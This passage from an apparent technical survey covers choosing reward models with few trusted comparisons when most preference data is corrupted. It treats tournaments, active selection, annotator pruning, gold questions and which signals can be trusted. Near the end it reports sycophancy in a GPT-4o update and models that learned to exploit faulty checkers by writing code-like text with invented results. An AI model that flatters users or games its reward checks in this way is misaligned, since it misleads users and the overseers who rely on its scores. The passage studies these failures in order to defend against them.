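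With 20 candidates, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the tournament needs 2 ln(380)/0.01, or about 1,190, trusted points to guarantee a final error of at most 0.5. Reducing that error to 0.1 requires a list accurate to 0.02 and about 29,700 trusted points. These are worst-case figures for candidates that are barely far enough apart to play a match. Matches between more distant candidates need far fewer points.

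### Asking only where candidates disagree

The tournament considers only the direction in which two candidates differ. The equivalent for reward models is to consider only the pairs of outputs that two candidates rank differently. The developer can find these pairs without the trusted judge, by running both candidates on as many unlabelled pairs as necessary. The developer then asks the judge about a random sample of the disagreements.

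If two candidates disagree on a share D of pairs, and one is right on a share s of those, their accuracies differ by D(2s − 1). With D = 10% and s = 75%, the gap is 5 percentage points. The uniform bound of 5,350 allows for any amount of disagreement, but here only the disputed tenth of the pairs can show which candidate is better.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the better candidate fails to win a majority of k disputed pairs with probability at most e^(−2k × 0.25²) = e^(−k/8). If the best of the 20 candidates has to beat all 19 others, a failure chance of 0.05/19 per match keeps the total failure chance to at most 0.05. Setting e^(−k/8) equal to 0.05/19 gives k = 8 ln(380), or about 48 trusted comparisons per match. An exact binomial calculation lowers this to 27.

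The developer needs only 19 of the 190 possible matches if the winner of each match stays on to face the next candidate. At 48 trusted comparisons per match, that takes about 910 comparisons. A knockout bracket also has 19 matches, but the best candidate plays at most five of them, so each match can have a 1% chance of failure. Each match then takes 37 comparisons (about 700 in total), or 19 by the exact calculation (about 360 in total).

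In a bracket, upsets can add up when several candidates are nearly equal. The best may lose to one that is slightly worse, which may then lose to another that is worse again. At D = 10%, an upset between candidates too close to reach the 75% mark loses less than 5 points, but five in a row could lose almost 25. Chen and colleagues' format avoids this because the candidate it returns must be undefeated against every distant rival.

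Stopping matches early saves more comparisons. Suppose a match continues until one candidate is six correct answers ahead. If the better candidate is right on 75% of disputed pairs, it loses with probability 1/(1 + 3⁶), or 1 in 730, and the match takes 12 comparisons on average. If neither candidate is better on those pairs, the match takes 36 on average. The developer can skip any match in which the candidates disagree on fewer than 5% of pairs, since their accuracies must be within 5 percentage points of each other.

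When one candidate is perfect and the judge never errs, each comparison on which two candidates disagree eliminates at least one of them. Nineteen comparisons chosen this way then achieve the same result as 120 random ones, and about five are enough if each comparison splits the remaining candidates in half.

### Active model selection

Active model selection uses similar methods to choose among finished models. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) gives an algorithm, Model Selector, that starts by assigning each model the same probability of being the best. After each trusted label, it multiplies a model's probability by 1 − ε if the model was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At ε = 0.25, each label that only one of two models gets right shifts the odds between them by a factor of 3 in that model's favor, so a lead of six such labels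 gives odds of 729 to 1. The algorithm then selects the next example to label, choosing the one expected to leave the least uncertainty about which model is best.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that write free text. Its method, Select-LLM, picks the query on which the plausible models' answers are least similar. When reward models compare two outputs, each model's answer is just its choice between them. If models with total probability W choose the first output, the similarity score is W² + (1 − W)², which is lowest at W = 1/2. Model Selector's rule also favors W = 1/2, so both methods send the trusted judge the pair that splits the remaining probability most evenly.

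Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets with 156 models. To find the best model, it needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative on each dataset. On six datasets, another method was ahead at first, but for no more than 16% of the labelling budget. These savings come from tasks with reference answers, and the paper doesn't cover human preferences. It also gives no theoretical guarantee, so a developer who needs a stated confidence level still has to rely on the bounds above.

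*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest label counts. Its method, CODA, estimates how often each model mistakes each category for each other category, and chooses labels that are likely to change the ranking. On 26 classification tasks, it found a model within 1% of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. Choosing by comparisons will often take more, because a label chosen from 126 categories carries more information than a choice between two answers. If each trusted choice matches the best of 20 candidates 75% of the time, it provides at most 0.19 bits. Identifying one candidate in 20 takes 4.3 bits, or roughly 23 comparisons even if each is perfectly chosen.

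CODA also starts by favouring models that agree with the consensus of all the candidates, which is risky when most data is corrupted. Kay and colleagues found that removing this starting point made the early results much worse on their tasks, where most models are presumably reasonable. But on a list built from mostly corrupted data, there may be only one good candidate, and the consensus may reflect a bias the others share. Equal starting probabilities are safer in this case, because a good candidate that starts with odds of 100 to 1 against it needs a lead of about four disputed labels to reach even odds.

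Over the first 100 labels, CODA did worse than random sampling on four of the 26 tasks, three of which had only two categories. On the worst task, its cumulative loss was about six times that of random sampling. Kay and colleagues examined the two worst cases, both with two categories, and attributed the poor results to unbalanced categories combined with strongly biased models. Putting the two answers in each comparison in random order can avoid the imbalance, because the first answer is then right about half the time.

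These methods all require the full pool of examples at the start. In a live product, comparisons arrive one at a time, and the developer must decide whether to send each one to a trusted judge before seeing the next. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) proposes Online LLM Picker for this case and tests it on collections of more than 130 language models.

### When the trusted judge makes mistakes

Trusted people also disagree with one another. Suppose the trusted judge is right 82% of the time, as honest judges are in the worked pair, and errs independently of the candidates. Every measured gap in accuracy is then multiplied by 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64, so a candidate that is right on 75% of disputed pairs agrees with the judge on 66%. Since the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, a match takes about 116 comparisons instead of 48, and the uniform bound rises from 5,350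 to about 13,000.

Eliminating candidates after a single mistake no longer works, because even a perfect candidate would have only about a one in 20 billion chance of agreeing with this judge on 120 comparisons in a row. The developer has to count disagreements instead, even with reason to believe that one candidate is perfect.

If trusted judgements are hard to get but pairs are plentiful, it is better to collect one judgement per pair than to have several judges vote on each. A majority of three independent judges, each right 82% of the time, is right about 91% of the time. With this kind of voting, a match takes about 70 pairs but 210 judgements, nearly twice as many judgements as with a single judge per pair. Voting makes sense mainly when disputed pairs are scarce.

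Disputed pairs can also be harder to judge. Two fairly accurate candidates probably disagree mostly on pairs whose outputs have similar rewards, and Bradley-Terry judges err most on those. If the two outputs differ in reward by only 0.2, a judge picks the better one 55% of the time, and a match takes about 4,800 comparisons. The developer can reduce this problem by choosing pairs on which both candidates predict a large reward gap, but in opposite directions. This changes the criterion slightly, because the match then picks the candidate that is better on clear disagreements.

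One paper offers evidence that this difficulty arises in practice. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests methods for choosing comparisons, mainly using simulated judges who always prefer the behaviour with the higher total reward. With crowdsourced human labels, none of the methods did better with chosen comparisons than with random ones. None learned a good reward model from either, so the result may reflect the quality of the labels more than the choice of pairs. A developer could guard against the difficulty by drawing some of the trusted comparisons at random.

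### A list with no good candidate

A tournament usually has a winner even when every candidate is bad, because a bad candidate can win every match against worse ones. The list may lack a good candidate because the honest fraction was smaller than the developer assumed, or because honest annotators did not share one set of preferences. Sometimes the outcome is a warning sign. In Chen and colleagues' format, the tournament may end without an undefeated candidate. If the judge is perfect and the list is supposed to contain a perfect candidate, the trusted comparisons may eliminate the whole list.

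The winner's score in the selection round is an unreliable check. If 20 candidates are no better than coin tosses and make independent errors, the highest scorer will, by luck, agree with about 58% of 120 trusted comparisons. The score on disputed pairs is also misleading because it leaves out the pairs on which the candidates agree, where they may all be wrong.

The developer should therefore hold back some trusted comparisons, drawn at random from all pairs, and test the winner on them. About 96 are enough to distinguish a candidate that agrees with the judge 75% of the time from one that agrees 50% of the time, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. The developer should compare the winner's agreement rate with the rate at which trusted judges agree with one another. If they agree on 70% of pairs, a winner that agrees with them on 68% has little room for improvement, while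 a winner at 55% suggests that no candidate on the list captures the honest preferences.

A developer can also train a reward model on a separate set of trusted comparisons and add it to the list as a 21st candidate. This raises the uniform bound by only about 40 comparisons, and the chosen model will then very likely be at most 5 points less accurate than the one trained on trusted data alone. If the trusted-data model is chosen, the untrusted data has added little.

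### Training on trusted data alone

Instead of using a list, one can ignore the untrusted data and fit a reward function to the trusted comparisons alone. For a linear reward with d features, getting within ε of the best possible accuracy takes about d/ε² comparisons. A computer stores each of the d weights with limited precision, so the number of possible reward functions is finite and its logarithm is proportional to d. Training on trusted data therefore amounts to choosing from a list of all these functions, and the d/ε² estimate follows from the union bound.

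With 100 features and a tolerance of 5 points, d/ε² is 40,000 comparisons, while choosing from a list of 20 takes 5,350. With 4,000 features, d/ε² rises to 1.6 million, but choosing from the list still takes 5,350. If a perfect reward function exists and the judge never errs, the requirement for 100 features falls to about d/ε, or 2,000 comparisons, and the requirement for the list falls to 120. In each case, the untrusted data reduces the number of trusted comparisons needed by replacing d with log m.

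Choosing from a list therefore saves no trusted comparisons when the list has to cover the whole space, as it does when corrupted annotators erase the information in single comparisons. As shown earlier, a list with a candidate within 30 degrees of every possible direction needs at least 2^d entries. For 100 features, the natural logarithm of 2^d is about 69, and the uniform bound gives about 58,000 trusted comparisons, more than the 40,000 for direct training. A better selection method would not help much, since choosing among 2^100 candidates takes at least 100 yes/no answers even when every answer is correct and perfectly informative.

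Direct training can also need fewer comparisons if they are chosen well, so the fairest baseline is direct training with active selection. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects informative pairs and proves a bound on the number of labels that depends on the particular problem instead of the worst case. In its experiments, the method consistently improved on earlier methods in reward model accuracy and in picking the best of several answers.

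*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) proves a stronger kind of guarantee. If the developer knows in advance all M feature vectors that a linear rule will classify, on the order of d log³d · log(2M/δ) expert labels are enough to classify them all correctly with probability 1 − δ, where d is the number of features. The developer must also know how close the vectors can come to the rule's boundary, and be able to sample unlabelled points from every direction. With 100 features, a million vectors, δ = 0.05 and a hidden constant of 1, the formula gives about 170,000 labels. For 10,000 vectors, it gives more than 120,000, so labelling every vector would take fewer labels.

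For averages of normally distributed points, the comparison is more exact. The average of k trusted points has a squared error of about d/k, so an error of ε takes d/ε² points. The list route takes about log L/ε², where log L is on the order of log²(1/α)/ε². It therefore needs fewer trusted points only if d exceeds a constant times

log²(1/α)/ε².

At α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, this threshold is 192 times the constant. The constant could be large because the tournament loses a factor of 5 in accuracy, so the list must be accurate to ε/5. Since the number of trusted points grows with 1/ε⁴, that alone multiplies the threshold by 5⁴ = 625, raising it to 120,000 features, although the constant in the list's length might lower it again.

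Choosing from the list looks much better when the candidates are far apart. In the earlier example with four clusters, the honest average was accurate to 0.02 per feature and the nearest other cluster was 60 away, so a single trusted point is enough to identify the honest cluster. Without the untrusted data, the same accuracy would take 2,500 trusted points.

### How few trusted points are possible

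For data with a corrupted minority and no trusted points, researchers know the best possible error at every level of corruption. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point under Constraints* (2026) proves that if a share ε < 1/2 of N normally distributed points is corrupted, the effective sample size is N(1 − 2ε), which falls to zero as ε approaches one half. With 10,000 points and 45% corruption, the effective sample size is 1,000.

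The best achievable error when most points are corrupted and a few are trusted was still unknown in 2025. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) studies datasets in which each point has its own known probability of corruption. Semi-verified learning is the case where this probability is zero for a few points and high for the rest. Their general method ignores all points above a corruption threshold, so here it uses only the k trusted points and has a squared error of about d/k, where d is the number of features. The paper's lower bound is smaller by a factor of √d, which is 10 for 100 features. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that d/k can't be the best achievable error when d is large, because earlier semi-verified methods had errors that did not grow with d.

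Chen and colleagues' result improves the upper bound. Solved for the error, it gives a squared error on the order of log(1/α)/√k for any number of features. A version of the two-worlds argument suggests that this is close to the best possible. Suppose the honest average is either +δ or −δ on each of j features, which gives 2^j possible averages. An adversary can make the untrusted data identical for all of them as long as jδ is at most about 1.25 log(1/α), because the possible distributions overlap so much that one dataset can contain a share α of each. The learner then has only the trusted points to find the signs. At δ = 1/√k, it gets about 16% of them wrong, and each wrong sign adds at least 1/k to the squared error. With j as large as possible, the total is about

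0.2 log(1/α)/√k.

This matches the upper bound up to a constant, provided the data has at least j features, where j is about 170 for 10,000 trusted points at α = 0.25. With fewer features, the same calculation gives an error on the order of d/k, so training on trusted data alone is close to optimal. Both calculations assume unlimited untrusted data and computing time. They don't show how much of either a learner needs to reach this rate, and Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs far too much of both to be practical when the target error is small.

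## Using trusted answers to remove unreliable annotators

A developer who is still collecting data can give each question to many annotators and ask a trusted expert about the ones they disagree on. Each expert answer shows which annotators were wrong, and the developer can stop using those annotators. Once honest annotators make up most of the pool, ordinary majority votes work again.

*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) proves that this takes very few expert answers if a share α of annotators never make mistakes, even if the others answer however they like. The theory covers items with yes/no labels. In preference data, an item is a pair of outputs and its label records which one is better.

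### When to believe a majority

Suppose 25 out of 100 annotators are honest and always right. At most 75 annotators can then be wrong on any question. If 90 annotators prefer a to b, at least 15 of them must be honest, so a is better. Any answer with more than 75 votes is right, whatever the corrupted annotators do.

If the larger side has 75 votes or fewer, the honest annotators could be on either side. Suppose 60 annotators choose a and 40 choose b. The developer asks the expert, who says b is better, and removes the 60 who chose a. All 25 honest annotators are among the remaining 40, so the honest share rises from 25% to 62.5%, and majority votes are right from then on. If the expert had said a, the developer would have removed 40 annotators and the honest share would have risen to 42%.

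The smaller side of a split question always has at least 25 votes, so each expert answer removes at least 25 corrupted annotators and no honest ones. Three expert answers are enough to remove all 75. Corrupted annotators can stay in the pool only by answering split questions correctly, which does no harm.

The attack that erases single comparisons fails when expert answers are used to remove annotators. If 25 of 100 annotators are honest and the 75 corrupted ones are wrong two times in three, the vote splits 50 to 50. One expert answer removes the 50 who were wrong and leaves 25 honest and 25 corrupted annotators. After that, any answer with more than 25 votes is right, because at least one honest annotator must have chosen it.

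### Keeping the cost constant

When the pool is too large to ask everyone every question, the developer polls a random sample. To allow for sampling error, Awasthi and colleagues accept a majority only if it exceeds 1 − α/4 of the sample, or 94% when the honest share α is 25%. Each expert answer is then guaranteed to remove at least a fraction α/8 of the pool, which lowers 1/α by at least 1/8. Raising the honest share from 25% to 75% lowers 1/α from 4 to 4/3, so it takes at most 22 expert answers. This number is of order 1/α and doesn't depend on dataset size. New recruits must answer the same expert-checked questions correctly before the developer uses their labels.

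Labelling every item accurately would still be expensive, because the number of votes needed per item grows with the logarithm of the number of items. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by training three classifiers and taking a majority vote among them. If each has error p on suitably chosen data, the vote has error at most 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.7% at p = 5%. Each classifier can therefore learn from a fairly small sample with careful labels:

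1. Train the first classifier on a random sample.
2. Search a large sample for items that the first classifier gets wrong, and train the second on a mixture in which half the items are such mistakes.
3. Train the third on items where the first two disagree.

The search in step 2 queries annotators one at a time about each item and drops the item as soon as most of the answers so far agree with the first classifier. If 70% of annotators are perfect and the classifier is right about an item, dropping it takes at most 2.5 answers on average. Only the few remaining items need careful labels, so for fixed α the average number of labels per item stays constant as the dataset grows. Whenever careful labelling reveals a split question, the developer gets an expert answer, prunes the annotator pool and starts again.

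The constant can be large. At α = 0.25, measuring the majority on 1,000 items to within α/8 takes about 6,200 votes per item, with a 1% chance of missing on at least one item. Once honest annotators make up 75% of the pool, about 90 votes per item are enough.

### Honest annotators who make mistakes

Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, let honest annotators err with probability up to η on each item. Wrong answers can now come from all the corrupted annotators and from a share η of the honest ones, which adds up to

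1 − α + ηα = 1 − (1 − η)α.

Except by chance, corrupted annotators and honest mistakes together can't produce a majority above this threshold, so the developer can believe any majority that exceeds it. The threshold is 75.4% at α = 0.25 and η = 1.5%. As before, the algorithm uses a stricter cut-off for samples, 1 − (1 − η)α/4.

Each expert answer now also removes the honest annotators who made a mistake on that item. Pruning helps only if honest annotators leave at a lower rate than the pool as a whole. Since the guaranteed removal is a share (1 − η)α/8 of the pool, the condition is η < (1 − η)α/8. Zeng and Shen simplify this to

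η < α/16.

If it holds, the number of expert answers and the average number of labels per item are again constant for fixed α. With its margins, the algorithm needs up to about 32 expert answers when α = 0.25 and η = 1.5%.

Ordinary preference data doesn't come close to meeting this condition. At α = 0.25, honest annotators may err on at most 1.6% of items, or 3.0% under the unsimplified condition. Two people who each err 1.6% of the time would agree on 97% of pairs, while real annotators typically agree on 60% to 75%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. The 1.6% limit also applies to every item, not just on average, so under the Bradley-Terry model every pair needs a reward gap of at least 4.1, nearly three times the gap in the worked pair.

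Corrupted annotators can get honest ones removed by answering correctly when honest annotators are likely to make mistakes. Suppose two answers differ in reward by only 0.2, so that honest annotators pick the worse one 45% of the time. All 75 corrupted annotators pick the better answer, as do 14 of the 25 honest ones. This 89% majority is below the 94% cut-off, so the developer asks the expert, who confirms the majority's choice. The developer then removes the 11 honest annotators who picked the worse answer, and the honest share falls from 25% to 16%.

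Much of the strictness comes from the safety margin for sampling. If the developer polled the whole pool and used the exact threshold, each expert answer would remove at least a share (1 − η)α of the pool. Pruning would then help whenever η < α/(1 + α), which is 20% at α = 0.25. But at η = 18%, raising the honest share to 70% takes nine expert answers in the worst case and leaves only about 17% of the honest annotators. A team that starts with 25 honest annotators would keep about four. A developer who can keep recruiting might accept that loss, but one with a fixed team could not.

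Honest mistakes also cluster on particular questions. Zeng and Shen cite a finding that more than 60% of respondents wrongly believed Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania. Removing everyone who got that question wrong would exclude most respondents, including many who are reliable on other topics.

The expert has to be right every time too. If honest annotators are perfect and the expert gets one split question wrong, the developer removes all the honest annotators at once. An expert who is right 82% of the time has only about a 1% chance of answering 22 questions without a mistake. Removing annotators only after several wrong answers is safer, but these theorems don't cover that version.

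For pools with no perfect annotators, Awasthi and colleagues offer a method that requires no expert, but most of the annotators must be good. It assumes that good annotators mislabel at most a fraction ε of items and bad ones at least 4ε. Two good annotators then disagree on at most 2ε of items, while a good and a bad one disagree on at least 3ε, so the method links annotators who rarely disagree and keeps the largest linked group. At ε = 18%, bad annotators would have to be wrong at least 72% of the time, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a pool that includes people who guess.

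### Using comparisons to save labels

Zeng and Shen's second algorithm is for cases where judging one item is harder than comparing two. For example, deciding whether a patient needs intensive care may take a specialist, while a junior doctor can often tell which of two patients is sicker. With language models, the harder judgment is whether an answer is good enough to show a user.

The algorithm sorts the items using the crowd's comparisons, then runs a binary search for the point in the ranking where verdicts change from bad to good. With 1,000 items, the search needs about ten verdicts. The total number of verdicts falls from order d/ε to about log(d/ε), where ε is the target error and d is the number of features for a linear rule. With 100 features and a 5% error, it falls from 2,000 to about 8, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. The algorithm still needs order d/ε comparisons,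 so it replaces hard questions with easier ones without reducing the total.

Most of the annotators who make comparisons can be corrupted too. If a share β of these annotators is honest, the condition becomes η < min(α, β)/16, and contested comparisons go to the expert, like contested verdicts. To find the first classifier's mistakes efficiently, the algorithm compares new items with two reference items, one on each side of the point where verdicts change. Before doing so, it checks on a random sample that the crowd rarely disagrees on comparisons with these items.

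Sorting requires all the items to lie on a single scale. Annotators may struggle to say whether a good poem is better than a good proof, and Bradley-Terry rewards aren't comparable across prompts. The method therefore suits answers to the same prompt, or answers to different prompts judged on a shared criterion such as harmfulness.

### Gold questions

Data collectors already use a simpler test, mixing in gold questions, whose answers they know, and removing annotators who get too many wrong. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or 30 for 900 labels. For the preference dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase, and the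 team removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary ones. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. Near-certain answers reduce the number of questions needed to tell careful annotators from guessers. If careful annotators are right 98% of the time and guessers 50%, a ten-question test with a pass mark of nine misclassifies fewer than 2% of either group. The earlier estimate for ordinary preference pairs was about 70 questions, with 5% misclassified.

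Liu, Cai and colleagues find suitable questions by picking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts check the selection. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with human labels on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. The expert check matters more when most data is corrupted, because a reward model trained on such data can be confidently wrong.

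In the paper's experiment with 90 paid annotators, gold questions chosen this way separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option", which are easy to spot. But if pay depends on passing, annotators have a reason to put in just enough effort to pass. In the paper's model, the employer incurs a loss because it can't observe effort directly, and this loss shrinks only as 1/√(n log n) with n gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4.

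Gold questions and pruning use opposite kinds of items. Nearly everyone who pays attention agrees on a gold question, so it catches carelessness but not bad judgement. An annotator who reads closely but always favours long, confident answers can pass. Contested questions can expose that annotator, but honest people also differ most on them. Liu, Wang and colleagues find that checking annotators against an expert works poorly for preferences for this reason, and they propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves instead.

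### Annotators who recognise the tests

Awasthi and colleagues model each annotator as a fixed rule that assigns a label to every item, which rules out annotators who behave differently when tested. In practice, test questions leak, especially if every recruit answers the same few. Someone with many accounts can see which accounts the developer removes, work out the expected answers, pass the test with new accounts and then lie on everything else. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* notes that workers flag gold (test) questions that come up repeatedly from a small pool.

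Trusted answers are also less useful when they are predictable. In the image-safety study *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), the expected answer to the attention checks was "Not at all harmful", so a rater who always chose it would have passed. The team therefore also flagged raters who chose "not harmful" unusually often.

Steinhardt and colleagues avoid leaks by having the manager rate items only after the annotators have finished. A developer can do the same by giving the expert a random selection of each annotator's completed work. This takes more of the expert's time but leaves no list of test questions to leak. Random checks can still miss rare lies, since an annotator who lies on 1% of items has a 74% chance of passing 30 checks. Pruning does better if many accounts lie about the same topic, because their answers split the vote there, so the expert is consulted.

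### Known reliability rates

A developer who has a track record for each source can use it to decide which data to keep. Chaudhuri and colleagues, whose method ignores points above a corruption threshold, also show how to set that threshold. For every possible cut-off t, the developer counts the N(t) points whose corruption rate is at most t, and picks the cut-off that minimises

k/N(t) + t².

The first term reflects sampling error, and the second reflects error caused by corruption. For the average of a bounded quantity, k is 1. For linear regression with normally distributed features, k is the number of features.

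Suppose a developer has 1,000 scores from experts with a 2% corruption rate, 20,000 from a vendor at 10% and 500,000 from the public at 40%. The table gives the value of the formula for each choice.

| Data kept | One average (k = 1) | Regression with 100 features (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.0014 | 0.1004 |
| Experts and vendor | 0.0100 | 0.0148 |
| All three | 0.1600 | 0.1602 |

Using the expert scores alone works best for estimating a single average. With 100 features, there are too few expert scores, and adding the vendor's scores helps. Adding the public scores, which make up 96% of the data, makes the result worse in both cases.

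The rates only need to be accurate to within a constant factor, and Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest estimating them from past performance. A hostile source can exploit this by answering honestly until its record is good and then lying. The rule also needs some fairly clean sources, because the two-worlds argument applies if every source is at least 50% corrupted. The theorems cover averages and numerical scores, so the rule is only a rough guide for comparisons.

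### Honest minorities

Tests that treat disagreement as error can remove people who answered honestly but hold different values. Suppose the 25 honest annotators split 15 to 10 over whether a joke is offensive, and the expert sides with the 15. The developer then removes the other ten. That is the intended result if the developer wants to learn the expert's values. If the aim is to represent everyone who answered sincerely, it is a mistake, and the developer cannot detect it from the remaining data.

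*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets on the quality of arguments, found three whose creators had excluded annotators for disagreeing with the others. Such exclusions can discard judgments that follow identifiable rules. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most of the demographic groups it examined had such rules for judging some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. It also found disproportionate disagreement with the gold-standard labels, so using an expert's labels instead of the majority's doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

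Standard methods for estimating annotators' competence have the same weakness. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority with different views on some items. Competence estimates from a standard model, which assumes one right answer per item, had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values. The paper's own model, which infers a separate answer for each group, reached 0.81. It requires each annotator's group as input, and the paper tested it with at most 25% of answers given at random, well short of a corrupted majority.

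Developers can reduce the risk by removing people only for errors that don't depend on values, such as missing a clear factual mistake. They can also review failures by hand. *Whose View of Safety?* considered whether a wrong answer to an attention check was reasonable, for example because the rater had chosen "Unsure" or left an explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers that don't reflect a preference and keeping stable disagreements as training data. In their data, removing inconsistent annotators shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100 and changed majority verdicts, so a developer should compare reward models trained with and without the removed annotators.

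## Which signals can serve as trusted, and how they mislead

Trusted judgements can pick a reward function from a list, or expose unreliable annotators, only if they meet three conditions:

- They come from the preferences the developer wants to learn, as in Charikar and colleagues' semi-verified model.
- They cover the situations in which the developer will use the reward model. Meister and Valiant's guarantee requires trusted answers on a random selection of all the items.
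- The candidates differ on them. A comparison on which every candidate agrees leaves the list unchanged.

No common source of judgements reliably meets all three requirements. Cheap sources tend to cover only some situations or reflect somebody else's preferences, and better ones are expensive.

### Comparisons by experts

Experts are the obvious choice when the developer wants to learn professional judgement. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare finished work from 44 occupations. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and experts agreed 71% of the time, about as often as the honest judges in the worked pair. With such judges, a match between two candidates takes about 116 comparisons, or more than 116 hours of professional time.

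Experts also respond to presentation. In *GDPval*, graders considered structure, style and formatting as well as correctness, and could sometimes guess which model had produced the work. If the trusted judges favour one candidate mainly on pairs where both outputs are correct, they are probably choosing based on presentation. Asking for separate verdicts on correctness and presentation lets the developer decide how much each should count.

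### Reactions and outcomes from real use

Users' reactions cover real situations better than any other signal, because they come from the prompts people actually send. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would mark a chatbot's reply with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

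The score predicts heart reactions very well, but it predicts only those. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot partly on this score, hearts rose by up to 28%, while its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Heavy training on the score could also produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, since users rarely react warmly to them.

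The signal is also sparse. Users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages, so a million messages yield about 1,000 hearts. At that count, a 10% difference between two chatbots is only about twice its standard error. Han and colleagues found that slower outcomes, such as whether users return, were harder to model. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) warns that a badly chosen reward can do harm for weeks before anyone notices. The paper's tests on past data can rule out a reward, but approving one requires a live trial.

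User signals work better when the developer's goal is the behaviour that the signals measure. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that training a video recommender on user signals raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training it on a reward model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on the company's standard tests and the users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it, then began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

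The experts' vague unease was the better predictor, although none of them had identified flattery as the problem. The warning sign is a rise in user ratings while another measure falls or experts object. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such grounds even when user tests look good.

### Answers a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, a computer can compare an answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. Each check uses almost no resources, but the checkers make mistakes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct mathematical answers in equivalent forms and ran them through four checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. In one library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, for example when a full stop followed the answer.

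One of the checkers tolerated a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. If a developer used this checker to choose between candidates, a candidate that correctly rejected 10,001 would lose the comparison. Tests for programs have similar gaps. Xin cites a finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, accept incorrect solutions.

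How much a checker's errors matter depends on their pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Moderate random errors only slowed training. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result.

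The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, because the model learned to produce whatever triggered the error. A developer therefore can't rely on one early audit to approve a checker. If the checker's reward keeps rising while accuracy on a hand-checked sample stalls, the model is probably exploiting an error. Xin's method of rewriting known answers finds many such errors in advance without human labels.

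### When trusted labels cover only easy questions

Checkable questions are often the easier ones, which can make trusted labels useless for choosing between candidates. Suppose two candidates agree on every easy question but disagree on 30% of the hard ones, and the better candidate is right on three quarters of those disagreements. It is then 15 percentage points more accurate on hard questions, but both candidates get the same score if the trusted labels cover only easy questions.

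If trusted labels exist only for easy questions, both candidates get the same score, whether the developer has a hundred labels or a million. Each label multiplies the odds between the candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. This ratio is always 1, so the odds never change.

By the bound used for matches between candidates, 24 trusted labels on disputed hard questions are enough to identify the better candidate with 95% confidence. It would take about 80 labels if the hard questions were drawn at random, and about 800 if the questions were drawn from the full set.

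Labels on easy questions can favour the wrong candidate, not just fail to separate the two. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, and one candidate is 1 point better than the other on those but 15 points worse on the hard ones. It gains 0.9 points of overall accuracy from the easy questions and loses 1.5 from the hard ones, so it is worse overall. Easy labels still favour it, and collecting more of them makes the wrong choice more certain.

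Comparing the candidates' answers on unlabelled questions of each kind reveals this problem. If the candidates rarely disagree on the kinds of questions that have labels but often disagree on other kinds, experts should label the disputed questions next.

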